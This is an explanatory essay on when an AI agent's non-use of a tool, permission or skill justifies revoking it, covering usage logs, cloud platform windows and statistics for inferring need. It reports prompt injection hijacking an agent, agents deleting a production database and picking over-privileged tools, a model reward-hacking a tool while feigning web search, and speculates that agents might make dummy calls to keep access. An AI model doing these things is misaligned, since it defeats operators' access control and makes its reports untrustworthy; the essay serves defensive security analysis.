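# When an AI agent's non-use of a capability justifies removing it

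## AI agents, their capabilities and the rules that remove what goes unused

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) lists an agent's components as a model, tools, credentials and an objective. A chatbot asked about an unpaid invoice only replies with text, while an agent with the right access can look up the invoice, email the customer and flag the account, often without a person approving the individual steps.

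A capability is anything an AI agent's operators can grant it and later take away: a tool, a permission or a stored skill. Abilities the model learned in training don't count, because no administrator can withdraw them by changing a setting.

A tool is an operation that the agent can call by name, such as "list the open issues in this repository". The model only produces text, so the program around it makes the call. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence under the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools. The program fetches the definitions of the available tools and puts them in the prompt with the user's request. The model picks a tool and writes its inputs, the program runs the call, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the request satisfied. Typically every definition goes into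 the prompt, including those of tools the agent has never called.

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource, such as writing to a particular repository. The outside system checks that the agent has the permission, which the agent proves with a credential such as an access token. Some agents have their own identity and credentials, and others use someone else's. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* that agents people build inside customer databases and project trackers often run on an employee's credentials.

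A skill is a written procedure, stored outside the model, that the agent retrieves when a task needs it. It might hold the steps for closing the monthly accounts, or a company's way of testing code before release. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a searchable catalogue of skills for coding assistants. Agents also create skills themselves by saving a procedure after it has worked once.

Parkinson and his co-authors give an example of how much of an agent's access can go unused. A coding assistant connects to GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with a broad access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools, on that repository. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after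 that may involve another repository.

### What an unused capability costs

The principle of least privilege holds that a program or user should have only the privileges necessary to complete its job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of it in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. Organisations rarely follow it fully, and agents make it harder to follow because their job changes with every request. Any fixed set of permissions that covers all of an agent's tasks will be too large for most individual tasks. Microsoft's guidance from July 2026 describes how the excess builds up. A team gives an agent broad read access because that is quick. The work then grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, so the team grants wider access than it intended, and nobody later reduces it.

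Excess permissions matter mainly because somebody else may use them. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case on GitHub in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token limited to reading the one public repository would have prevented this. A history of not using the extra permissions would not have protected the user, since the attack works just as well on a permission that has gone unused for a year.

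Agents also misuse access with no attacker involved. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that deletes something it shouldn't have while automating a repair. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) lists real accidents, including one in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database. Agents do not reliably pick the least powerful tool that can do a job. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

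Tool definitions also take up room in the prompt, which idle permissions do not. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba Cloud, measured the effect on models from 2025. The definitions of 120 networking tools came to more than 166,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill by) on two of the models. On one of them, a single round of choosing a tool and writing its inputs took over 100 seconds with 120 tools and over 200 seconds with 180. Accuracy also fell, and the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

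Trimming the tool list helped in two studies, but a third had mixed results. In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu, 2026), showing the model one tool per step instead of 100 cut token use by about 90%, and success matched that of the strongest rival method. Researchers at Meta, in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from short lists of varying length, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. *InData* (2025) gave models either all 100 tools or only those a verified solution required. Smaller models did better with the shorter list, while large models did better with all 100 tools.

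The burden therefore depends on the model, and it is a weaker argument for removal than it looks, because an operator can shorten the list without revoking anything. The system that Li and colleagues built keeps more than 3,000 tools available but shows the agent only the handful that match its request. This shortens the prompt but doesn't improve security, because a hijacked agent can still ask for the hidden tools. The main reason to remove a capability is exposure to hijacking and error.

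### How much authority goes unused

Nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell products for finding or removing excess access. The figures may still be right, but their source is a reason to check what each one counts.

In March 2026, Oso, which sells permission controls for agents, and Cyera, a security vendor, announced the largest recent figure for unused permissions, 96%, in Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026). They examined 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions, and found that workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days. The method counts use fairly generously, because someone who can read 500 sales records and opens one has used that permission in full. However, much of the unused access belongs to people who never touched the application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action in the 90 days, and Oso reports that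 those who did used 17% of their permissions. That 17% is more informative for an agent in daily use. Both figures describe human workers, so they indicate what an agent would inherit from an employee, but not how much of it the agent would leave unused.

Oso and Cyera overstate the novelty of their study when they call it the first empirical measurement of how enterprise access is used, because Microsoft had been publishing a similar count for cloud systems since 2021. Another popular figure, that identities use 1% of their permissions, comes from Microsoft's count. Parkinson's paper attributes it to "one vendor's" analysis. The figure can be traced through a Microsoft blog post (2023) to the company's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on over 500 risk assessments and ends with an advertisement for Microsoft's permission-management product.

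The 1% figure deserves some caution, first because the report gives no period for it, and a share of permissions "used" means little without one. Second, over half of all identities were "super admins" with access to every resource and all of the more than 40,000 available permissions, and no person or program could use more than a small fraction of those. The figures for "workload identities", meaning software such as apps, services and scripts, are more relevant to agents. These identities used under 5% of their permissions, and over 80% of them were inactive. A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put overall use at 2%, across 209 million identities.

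Parkinson and colleagues also cite an academic count from 2022, in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) were over-privileged. This count did not come from a vendor, but it measures how many workflows have broader access than they should, so a workflow with one surplus permission counts the same as one with fifty.

The best figures on agents themselves come from Arrakis Security, another vendor, which studied thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days and 44% had not run in 180. The dormant agents still had their credentials, and outsiders could have started about a quarter of them through an unsecured web address. The figures cover whole agents, so they leave out unused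 tools in active agents.

The label "dormant" can also cover agents that are still in use. Pogorelec points out that some of the agents run on monthly or quarterly schedules. A 60-day test would flag an agent that runs every 91 days in about one check out of three, because the last 31 days of each cycle fall past the limit. Neither this study nor any of the others gives a figure for how much of the idle access was needed later.

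### The windows now in use

A revocation rule removes a capability after a stated period without use. The observation window is the period over which someone records use before deciding whether to remove the capability. On the big cloud platforms, it is nearly always 90 days.

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer looks for permissions, roles, passwords and access keys that have gone unused. The November 2023 launch post, *IAM Access Analyzer updates*, gives a default window of 90 days. Customers can now choose anything from 1 to 365 days, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*, and the service evaluates only permissions that have existed for the whole window. AWS Security Hub also flags unused access, but it uses a fixed 90-day window and checks again every 24 hours, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*. Both services leave the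 removal to the customer.

Google Cloud looks back 90 days at most. By default it also waits for 90 days of data before recommending that anyone lose a role, though customers can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for project-level recommendations. It never applies recommendations automatically, and it tries to predict which unused permissions someone will need again. Huawei Cloud is unusual in capping the window for unused permissions at 7 days, even when the customer asks for a longer one (*Creating an Unused Access Analyzer*).

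AWS gives no reason for choosing 90 days in the launch post, the set-up instructions or the Security Hub documentation. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* comes closest to giving one when it warns that shorter waits bring recommendations sooner but that their accuracy "might be affected". That is surely right, but it doesn't explain why accuracy is good enough at 90 days, or how much worse it gets at 30. The most likely explanation is that 90 days is about a quarter and companies like to review things quarterly, which has no obvious connection with how long an agent goes between uses of a permission.

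Windows tend to be shorter in advice written for agents. *Reduce AI Agent Over-Privilege* (2026), from the agent security vendor Obsidian Security, recommends recording an agent's tool calls for 14 to 30 days and cutting its access down to what those calls required. Obsidian calls a 90-day gap between reviews "a breach window" because new agents appear every week, and agents chain actions together in seconds and change their behaviour with every prompt.

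These are good reasons to worry about leaving excess access in place, but they don't show that two weeks of data can identify it. If anything, the last reason suggests that it can't. Obsidian's own example is an agent that does sales support today and may have to summarise contracts tomorrow, and two weeks of that agent's records are a poor guide to what it will do the following month. Obsidian seems to partly recognise the risk, since it also tells operators to try the reduced permissions in a test mode that logs violations without blocking them, and to keep a way of reversing the change.

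Microsoft recommends removing "stale permissions" from agents and names no window at all.

AWS's guidance for agents is more careful than its product defaults. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* calls for starting an agent with no permissions, issuing credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, and checking for unused access every quarter. Its companion, *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, adds a weekly check of automated findings and formal reviews whose frequency depends on the agent's risk, so an agent that can write to production data is reviewed more often than one that only answers questions. The guidance covers how often to review access but gives no agent-specific figure for how long a permission must go without use before it counts as unused.

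AWS does insist on human reviewers, because automation cannot supply context such as "whether a technically unused permission is still needed for upcoming work". In the same document, it recommends replacing guesswork about which permissions an agent still needs with usage data. These two statements are in tension. A log records only what an agent has done, so someone who relies on it still has to guess about upcoming work, though with better information about the past.

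Two permissions might each go unused for 90 days, one for a data migration that finished in the spring and the other for filing a tax return due next week. Their logs look identical, so any 90-day rule treats them alike. To judge whether such a rule is sensible, an operator has to choose a horizon, which is the future period over which a later need would count against the removal. The operator also has to define a need, which here means an occasion on which the agent would do its task worse, or not at all, without the capability. Choosing the length of the window then means estimating how likely it is that a capability unused for that long will be needed within the horizon.

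## The step from "not used" to "not needed"

An operator who removes a tool after 90 idle days has observed that the agent did not use it, and concludes that the agent can do without it from now on. The argument that connects the two has five premises:

1. The log records every use of the capability.
2. The log shows no use during the observation window.
3. If the agent did not use the capability during the window, it did not need it then.
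4. The horizon will resemble the window.
5. A later need would cost less than leaving the capability in place.

So the operator should remove the capability. If a premise is false, the capability may still be useless, but the lack of recorded use is not a good reason to think so.

### What the log misses and what it adds

AWS records when an identity last accessed each service and tells customers what those records omit. For individual operations, they cover only management actions, such as creating or deleting a storage folder, and not work on the data inside. If an agent reads invoices from cloud storage every morning, the records will show that it uses the storage service but not that it reads files. AWS also doesn't track PassRole, which lets an agent hand a role to another AWS service so that the service can act with that role's permissions. This gap matters because a hijacked agent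 could use PassRole to act with more power than it has itself. An operation can therefore be missing from the list even though the agent uses it, because AWS doesn't track it yet.

Logs also count some things that aren't uses. On Google Cloud, a program can check which permissions on a list it holds, and Google counts the check as a use of every permission on the list. An agent that runs this check at the start of each session would make them all look used. AWS's service-level records include attempts that AWS refused, so an agent that keeps trying a forbidden service is recorded as having accessed it.

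Usage logs also may not show who made a call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that when unregistered agents run on shared keys, the receiving system may get only a generic key and be unable to attribute the call to anyone. A similar problem arises with the agents Markovic described, which run on an employee's credentials. If the employee uses a permission every day and the agent never does, the log still shows the permission in daily use.

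Missing log entries lead operators to remove capabilities the agent needs, and spurious entries lead them to keep capabilities it doesn't need. Operators can prevent some of these errors by logging calls in the program that runs the agent, since every tool call has to pass through it.

An operator can easily check whether the log shows any use of a capability in the window, but if the window is counted in days, the agent may have done little in that time. Arrakis found dormant agents that had used none of their tools, but this doesn't show which tools the agents would call if they ran. Some skill libraries count attempts instead of days. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) delete a skill once their agent has made five attempts in a row without selecting it.

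A yes-or-no test also discards information. A 90-day rule treats a service that the agent last used 91 days ago the same as one it has not used in over a year. AWS keeps service records for at least 400 days, so an operator can often tell the two apart.

### Four reasons a capability goes unused

There are at least four ways for a capability to go unused, and the agent's need for it differs between them.

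The simplest explanation for non-use is that no occasion arose. If nobody asked for a refund, the agent had no need to call the refund tool. Removing the tool could still cause trouble later, when somebody does ask for one.

Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) give a less obvious case in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*. A skill for streaming from a living-room camera contains tips on operating the camera and a rule that everyone affected must consent. If every test request already has consent, deleting the rule changes nothing, so it looks as redundant as the tips. Using four models, they pruned twelve skills by deleting each clause whose removal did not hurt performance on authorised tasks, which removed over 94% of the clauses. In new tests that included requests without proper authority, the trimmed versions of all twelve skills led to unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6-sol took none in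 108 trials with the full skills, but took 43 with the trimmed ones. The pruning relied on test results rather than a usage log, but a log from a period when everyone consented would also fail to show that the consent rule was needed.

The agent may also have reached its goal with a different tool. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models have systematic preferences among tools that do the same job, so one of two equivalent tools can go unused for reasons unrelated to quality. Removing the unused tool does little harm as long as the preferred one keeps working. But if the preferred tool is slower, or has wider access than the task requires, the agent needed the other tool and failed to use it.

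In large collections, the agent may never have been offered the capability, because many systems search the collection first and show the model only a few results. *SkillAny* (2026) describes an agent that had to set the homepage link on its GitLab profile. The library contained a skill for this, but the agent was on a page listing projects, and the search looked for skills matching the current page, so it returned skills for browsing projects. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* reports that on a benchmark with 3,251 tools, a fixed shortlist of five included the correct tool for 64.7% of requests. With a shortlist of that size, a tool that the search always ranked sixth would never be used, even if the agent needed it.

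Finally, the agent may not have known of the capability, or may have overlooked it in a long list. The agent usually sees a skill's name and a short description, and has to decide whether to open the full text. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested how well this works as a library grows. The researchers took 82 tasks with known relevant skills, kept those skills installed, and added irrelevant ones. With no additions, three open-weight models opened 73.6% of the relevant skills. With 1,000 additions they opened 27.4%, and in about half of all runs they opened no skill at all. The models could still recognise the right skills in the same crowded library, picking 73.9% of them when asked only to choose skills without doing the task.

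In this experiment, the agents often did worse for lack of skills that would appear as unused in a log. The share of tasks solved within three tries fell from 51.6% to 38.6% as the library grew. It returned to 51.6% when a separate step picked out a few skills in advance, with the 1,000 irrelevant skills still in the library. This wasn't true of every model. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.6 went from opening 81.3% of the relevant skills to 30.9%, but its success rate only fell from 64.9% to 62.2%, so it could apparently manage without most of the skills it skipped.

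### How non-selection sustains itself

A capability that the selection step never offers to the agent cannot build up a record of use. If the operator then prunes capabilities by use, or ranks search results by past use, the poor record keeps the capability from being offered. The same happens to a skill whose description is so vague that the agent never opens it. A longer observation window does not help, because a tool will go unused for as long as it isn't offered.

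Parts of this loop have appeared in experiments. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents that search for tools repeatedly during long tasks. In its default setting, 74.1% of the failed calls that made no progress went to tools from recent searches. In 44.7% of the cases where a tool that could have made progress was available, that tool had come up more than two searches earlier. This bias operates within a single task. In *SkillAny*, a bias carries over between tasks because the agent learns new skills only from successful attempts. It gains few skills from operations it fails at, so it has less help with them next time. In the GitLab run, the six skills retrieved most often were all for reading information, and there were few skills for changing anything.

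Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Gain* that a retired skill no longer comes up in searches, so later use cannot correct a mistaken retirement. The log will continue to show zero uses, which an operator could easily take as confirmation that the skill was not needed.

Mistaken removals are somewhat easier to detect for permissions than for tools or skills. If an agent tries an operation it no longer has permission for, the outside system refuses and can log the refusal. AWS directs customers to its CloudTrail logs to see which calls succeeded and which it denied. A refusal is good evidence that the agent would have used the permission, though not necessarily that it needed it. If an operator removes a tool or skill, the agent usually won't try to call it, because nothing in the prompt mentions it. The agent will do the task some other way, or do it badly.

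An operator can test whether an unused capability is needed by pointing the agent to it on tasks where it should help. If the agent still doesn't use it and does just as well, the earlier non-use becomes some evidence that the capability isn't needed.

### When the future differs from the window

Suppose the log is complete and the agent did not need the capability for 90 days. The next 90 days will be similar only if the agent and its work stay similar, and agents change faster than most software.

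Changing the model can change which capabilities an agent uses. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested two models with the same 83 skills in the same agent program. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none. Anyone who removed unused skills based on the DeepSeek agent's log would have removed all 83, including the 27 that GPT-5.5 used.

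A new prompt can have a similar effect. On ten of their tasks, Liu and colleagues added an instruction to consider skills before starting work. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, the share of relevant skills that the agents opened rose from 18.6% to 44.6%, although the tasks and skills were unchanged.

New duties matter most and are the hardest to see in a log. A coding assistant that moves from summarising issues to fixing builds will need write permissions it has never used. New duties can also arise at certain times of the year without anyone reassigning the agent. Alibaba Cloud's *Govern permissions with Access Analyzer*, which uses a 90-day period by default, warns that a permission unused in that time may still be necessary for quarterly settlements or release deployments.

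Surapani and colleagues list a change of model or prompt among the events that should lead to an agent's authority being revoked. Such a change is also a reason to restart the observation window for a usage log, because ninety days without use under an old model and prompt are weak evidence about what the agent will do with new ones.

Google tries to rely less on the agent's own history. Its recommender uses a machine-learning model to find permissions that are often used together. If many users of permissions A and B also use C, the model predicts that another user of A and B may need C, even if C doesn't appear in that user's log. The model also takes into account which permissions Google groups together in its standard roles and how similar the permissions' names are in meaning. This is sensible, because other users' logs can cover situations the agent hasn't encountered yet. It will presumably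 work less well for an agent with an unusual mix of tasks, because the patterns come from Google Cloud's customers in general.

### Capabilities that are valuable because they are available

The last premise is that the disadvantages of keeping the capability outweigh the risk of needing it after it is removed. This can be false even when the agent is unlikely to need the capability again.

An agent that looks after a company's servers may have permission to restore the database from a backup, and in a good year it never does so. The permission is still worth having, because it might save the database in a bad year, and the company benefits from being able to count on it in the meantime. Everyone hopes that a capability like this will go unused for a long time. Alibaba Cloud cites standby and disaster recovery accounts, which are normally idle but critical when the main system fails. It tells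 customers to dismiss the warning about such an account rather than delete the account.

Emergency accounts tend to have powerful permissions, so exposure may be high too, and their value in an emergency isn't enough by itself to justify keeping them. The log isn't enough to decide the question either, because it helps us estimate how likely a need is, but not how much harm would result from lacking the capability when the need comes.

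### Calls made to keep a grant

Once people know that a capability is kept only if it is used, they have a reason to use it just to keep it. Software developers already do this. GitHub turns off scheduled jobs in a public repository after 60 days without activity. A free add-on, *Keepalive Workflow*, makes a dummy change to the repository when the last real one is 50 days old. *Keep Alive*, from PagoPA, the company behind Italy's public payments platform, makes an empty change with the message "Keeping the repository alive". GitHub's activity record for such a repository mostly reflects the 60-day rule and no longer shows whether anybody is working on it.

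The owners of these repositories aren't necessarily doing anything wrong. A scheduled job can be useful for years without anyone editing the code, so the inactivity rule misclassified some useful jobs, and people worked around it. But owners of useless jobs can use the same workaround just as easily.

An agent's owner could do the same by scheduling a harmless call to every tool every 80 days. On Google Cloud, one call per resource might be enough because of how Google counts permission tests. In principle, the agent could do it too, if it knew of the rule and had some reason to keep its access.

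Models can learn to make needless tool calls when something rewards them for it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking used a calculator tool in a way the company classed as deceptive. According to OpenAI's explanation, as quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The reward came from training, and the model was not trying to keep access to a tool. Neither this case nor the GitHub add-ons test whether agents or their owners would make needless calls to keep access under a revocation rule. The GitHub cases make it quite likely that owners would, at least where the rule often removes things they need, but whether agents would do so on their own is speculation.

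### Use without need

Even when an agent uses a capability honestly, that doesn't prove it needed the capability. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the 544-scenario test that Parkinson and colleagues cited. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could do the job. Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 64.9% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, and GPT-5.2 mostly did it after a lower-privilege tool had failed. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a higher-privilege tool after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. The failures were temporary, such as connection errors, and unrelated to privileges.

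Any rule that removes tools based on use can remove the wrong one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a calendar request that an agent can answer with either a tool that only reads the calendar or one that can also reach email and files. If the agent habitually picks the broad tool, after 90 days the log shows steady use of that tool and none of the narrow one. The rule then removes the narrow tool and keeps the broad one, which is the reverse of what least privilege calls for.

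Agents also call tools just to explore. *PRISM* (2026) tests whether tools are needed by removing them and checking whether the task still succeeds. It found that a rule based on call frequency mistook exploratory calls for necessary ones. The same caution applies to skills. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent can use a skill in a successful run even if the skill didn't cause the success.

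### The case for acting on non-use anyway

Inferring need from logs can go wrong in many ways, but operators mostly can't measure need directly. Doing so would require comparing what happened with the capability to what would have happened without it, and an ordinary run shows only one of the two.

*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) directly tests whether a coding agent needs its skills and rules. Giampieri's tool replays saved tasks several times with an item and several times without it, and deletes the item only if removing it does no measurable harm. It never deletes an item that the agent didn't use in the tests, because Giampieri considers such non-use "absence of evidence, not evidence of uselessness". He uses logs only to choose what to test.

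The log already exists, but replays take more time and tokens. The agents in Liu's study needed an average of 15.3 minutes and 485,000 input tokens per run. At that rate, testing one skill on ten tasks, three times with it and three times without, would take about 15 hours of running time and 29 million tokens. That may be fine for a dozen skills, but a cloud identity can hold thousands of permissions.

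Replays are also no better than logs at detecting rare needs. If none of the saved tasks calls for the skill, a replay can't show whether the agent will need it later. Asking the owner can help identify what planned work will require, and Alibaba Cloud recommends it for critical systems, but owners have little reason to give up access when keeping it has no downside for them.

Non-use is imperfect evidence that a tool is not needed. An agent that often needs a tool and can find it will normally use it within a few weeks, so a log showing no use over that time makes at least frequent need unlikely. In experiments by Tam and colleagues, deleting persistently unused skills improved results by 4.1% on average, even though the deletion rule had no information about why the agent hadn't used them.

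Refusing to remove capabilities for non-use also has a drawback. Giampieri's tool keeps every skill that the agent never opens, but each one takes up only a line or two of the prompt. An operator who applied the same policy to permissions would keep every permission the agent never uses, and a hijacked agent could use any of them.

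## What a period without use shows when demand is steady

How much an operator can learn from an empty log depends on how uses arrive over time. The simplest assumption is steady demand, in which the agent uses the capability at random moments and at a constant average rate. Under steady demand, 90 days without a use is fairly weak evidence, even if the log is complete and the agent uses the capability exactly when it needs it.

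### How often a useful tool goes silent

Statisticians call this the Poisson model. Its only parameter is the demand rate λ (lambda), the average number of uses per unit of time. Uses are independent, so a use today doesn't change the chance of a use tomorrow.

We can find the chance of no use in a window of length T by dividing the window into many short slices of length d. The chance of a use in any one slice is about λd, so the chance of no use in that slice is about 1 − λd. The chance of no use in all T/d slices is then about (1 − λd)^(T/d). As the slices shrink, this approaches e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718.

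If an agent uses a tool once a year on average, the expected number of uses in 90 days, λT, is 90/365, or about 0.247. The probability of no use is e^(−0.247), or about 0.78, so the tool will go unused in about 78% of 90-day windows even though the agent's need for it hasn't changed. For that probability to fall to 5%, λT must be about 3, which requires a window of about three years.

| Average demand | Chance of no use in 90 days | Window with a 5% chance of no use |
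|---|---|---|
| Once a week | under 0.001% | 3 weeks |
| Once a month | 5% | 3 months |
| Once a quarter | 37% | 9 months |
| Twice a year | 61% | 18 months |
| Once a year | 78% | 3 years |
| Once in five years | 95% | 15 years |

A 90-day window works well for a tool with weekly demand and tolerably for one with monthly demand. A tool with quarterly demand will look unused in more than a third of checks.

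The rate should count separate occasions, because calls often come in bursts. An agent might call a log-reading tool twelve times in a year, all while repairing a single failed build. That is one occasion, so the share of 90-day windows with no calls should be much closer to the 78% in the table than to the 5% expected if the twelve calls were counted separately.

### What 90 silent days rule out

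Usually the operator doesn't know the rate and has to infer it from the period without use. The standard shortcut is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained for doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

The same formula gives the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of use. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives the rate at which there was only a 5% chance of seeing no use during the window. That rate is λ = −ln(0.05)/T, or 2.996/T, which rounds to 3/T. At any higher rate, seeing no use would have been even less likely, so 3/T is the upper bound. For a 90-day window, the bound is 3 uses per 90 days, or about twelve a year.

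The bound is three uses per window, however long the window is. Seven days without use, the most that Huawei Cloud considers, rule out only rates above three uses a week. Fourteen days, the shortest period Obsidian advises, rule out only rates above three uses every two weeks.

"95% confidence" means that if someone repeated the observation many times, the method would give a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this tool has a 95% chance of a rate below twelve a year. The confidence level is a choice. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system that estimates how many records meet a criterion by checking a sample, uses 90% when the sample contains no matches. Using 90% here would replace the 3 with 2.303 and lower the bound for 90 days without use to about nine uses a year.

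Medicine has used the rule of three for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast dye for X-rays is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new dye has a reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on the new dye's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The old dye would have had a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients, so the new dye's clean record can't show that it is any safer. A tool used once a year on average has the same chance of going unused for 90 days.

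The bound is even less helpful for deciding whether to remove a tool. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that the chance of a use in the next year is below 5%. That requires a rate below about 0.051 uses a year, and by the rule of three, establishing such a rate takes 3/0.051, or about 58 years, without a use. No operator will wait that long, so anyone who removes a tool after 90 days is relying on something besides the lack of use.

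Combining records from several agents can shorten the wait. NASA (2023) applies the same formula to electronic parts by multiplying the number of parts by the hours of testing. Similarly, twelve identical agents that all leave a tool unused for 90 days provide almost three years of observation, enough to rule out rates above about one use a year per agent. But the agents must be alike and their work must be independent. If all twelve spent the quarter on the same project, their logs may contain little more information than one agent's log.

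Checking many tools at once weakens the conclusion. Suppose an agent has 40 tools and uses each of them once a month on average. About two will go unused in any given 90-day window by chance, and a 90-day rule would remove them. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected bound, which replaces −ln(α) with ln(M/α) to cover M items at confidence 1 − α. For 40 tools and 90 days, the upper bound on each tool's rate of use rises from 12 to 27 uses a year.

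Colombi and colleagues warn that correcting only for the tools that turned out to be unused makes the bound less reliable than stated. If 10 of the 40 tools were unused, for example, M should not be set to 10, because luck helped decide which 10 those were. They also derive tighter bounds that make proper use of the counts for all the tools.

### Silence when the rate is already known

Suppose the operator has years of records and knows that the agent uses a tool once a year on average and that this rate won't change. The tool then goes unused for 90 days. The chance that it will go unused for the next 90 days is still 78%, the same as if the agent had used it yesterday or hadn't used it for two years.

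When demand is steady and uses are independent, a long wait makes the next use neither more nor less likely. Reliability engineers rely on the same property. *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021), from the American standards body ASTM, applies it to parts that fail at a constant rate, where a new part and an old part that still works are equally likely to fail in the next hour. A use of a capability corresponds to the failure of a part.

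When demand is steady, a period without use can change a forecast only if the operator was unsure about something. It can lower the estimate of an uncertain rate of use or raise the probability that use has ended for good, for instance because the agent's duties changed.

Suppose a new tool is equally likely to be one that is used once a week on average or one that is used once a year. After 90 days without use, it is almost certainly a yearly tool, since a weekly tool would go unused that long less than once in 300,000 such periods. But a yearly tool still has a 63% chance of being used at least once in the next year, so an operator planning for that year shouldn't conclude that the agent can do without it.

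### Forecasting the next year

In practice there are more than two possible rates, and the usual approach is Bayesian. The operator starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the log.

The convenient prior for a Poisson rate λ is the gamma distribution. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), where a is the shape parameter and b is the rate parameter. These behave roughly like a record of a uses in b days of earlier observation, though a doesn't have to be a whole number.

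The update is easy. A silent window of length T has probability e^(−λT) at rate λ, so the operator multiplies the prior by that, and the result is another gamma distribution with the same a and with b + T in place of b. The chance of no use during a horizon of length H is then the average of e^(−λH) over the updated distribution:

chance of no use in the next H = ((b + T) / (b + T + H))^a

Setting b to 0 means that the operator counts no observation time from before the window. The answer then depends only on a and on the ratio of the window to the horizon. The table gives the results for a tool that has not been used for 90 days.

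| Shape a (with b = 0) | Chance of use in the next 90 days | Chance of use in the next 365 days | Silence required before the 365-day chance falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 19 years |
| 0.5 | 29% | 56% | 9 years |
| 0.1 | 7% | 15% | 18 months |

The log is identical in all three rows, but the chance of a use within the year ranges from 15% to 80%, entirely because of a, which sets how much weight the prior gives to very low rates. With a = 1, rates between 1 and 10 uses a year get ten times as much weight as rates between 0.1 and 1. With a = 0.1, they get only about 1.3 times as much, so the prior gives substantial weight to the possibility that the agent needs the tool only once a decade or once a century.

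None of these is obviously the neutral choice. The first spreads belief evenly over all rates, so it treats a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 uses a day as being as likely as a rate between 0 and 1. The second is the Jeffreys prior, a common default in statistics. As *a* approaches zero, the forecast approaches certainty that the agent will never use the tool, however short the window was.

Winkler and colleagues found the same problem in the medical version, where each patient either has a reaction or doesn't. Standard "noninformative" priors, which statisticians choose to avoid influencing the answer, gave upper limits on the new dye's reaction rate ranging from almost zero to 1.8%. With only 20 patients, the highest limit was 13.3%. These priors usually give similar answers once there is a reasonable amount of data, but not when nothing has happened yet, which is the only time a removal rule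 applies. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts in this situation should use a prior built from real information.

### Where a prior can come from

For the new dye, Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with an average equal to the old dye's known risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the new dye's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk fell to 0.022%. The 95% upper limit on the risk was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

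That sevenfold drop in expected risk seems large for a result the old dye would have produced 78% of the time. It happens because the two assumptions together imply a prior with a shape of only 0.042, which puts a lot of weight on risks very close to zero. Much of the drop depends on the 95% figure, which was a judgement, although the average came from data. However, the article also checks other priors with the same average, and the 95% limit stays below 0.4% for all of them.

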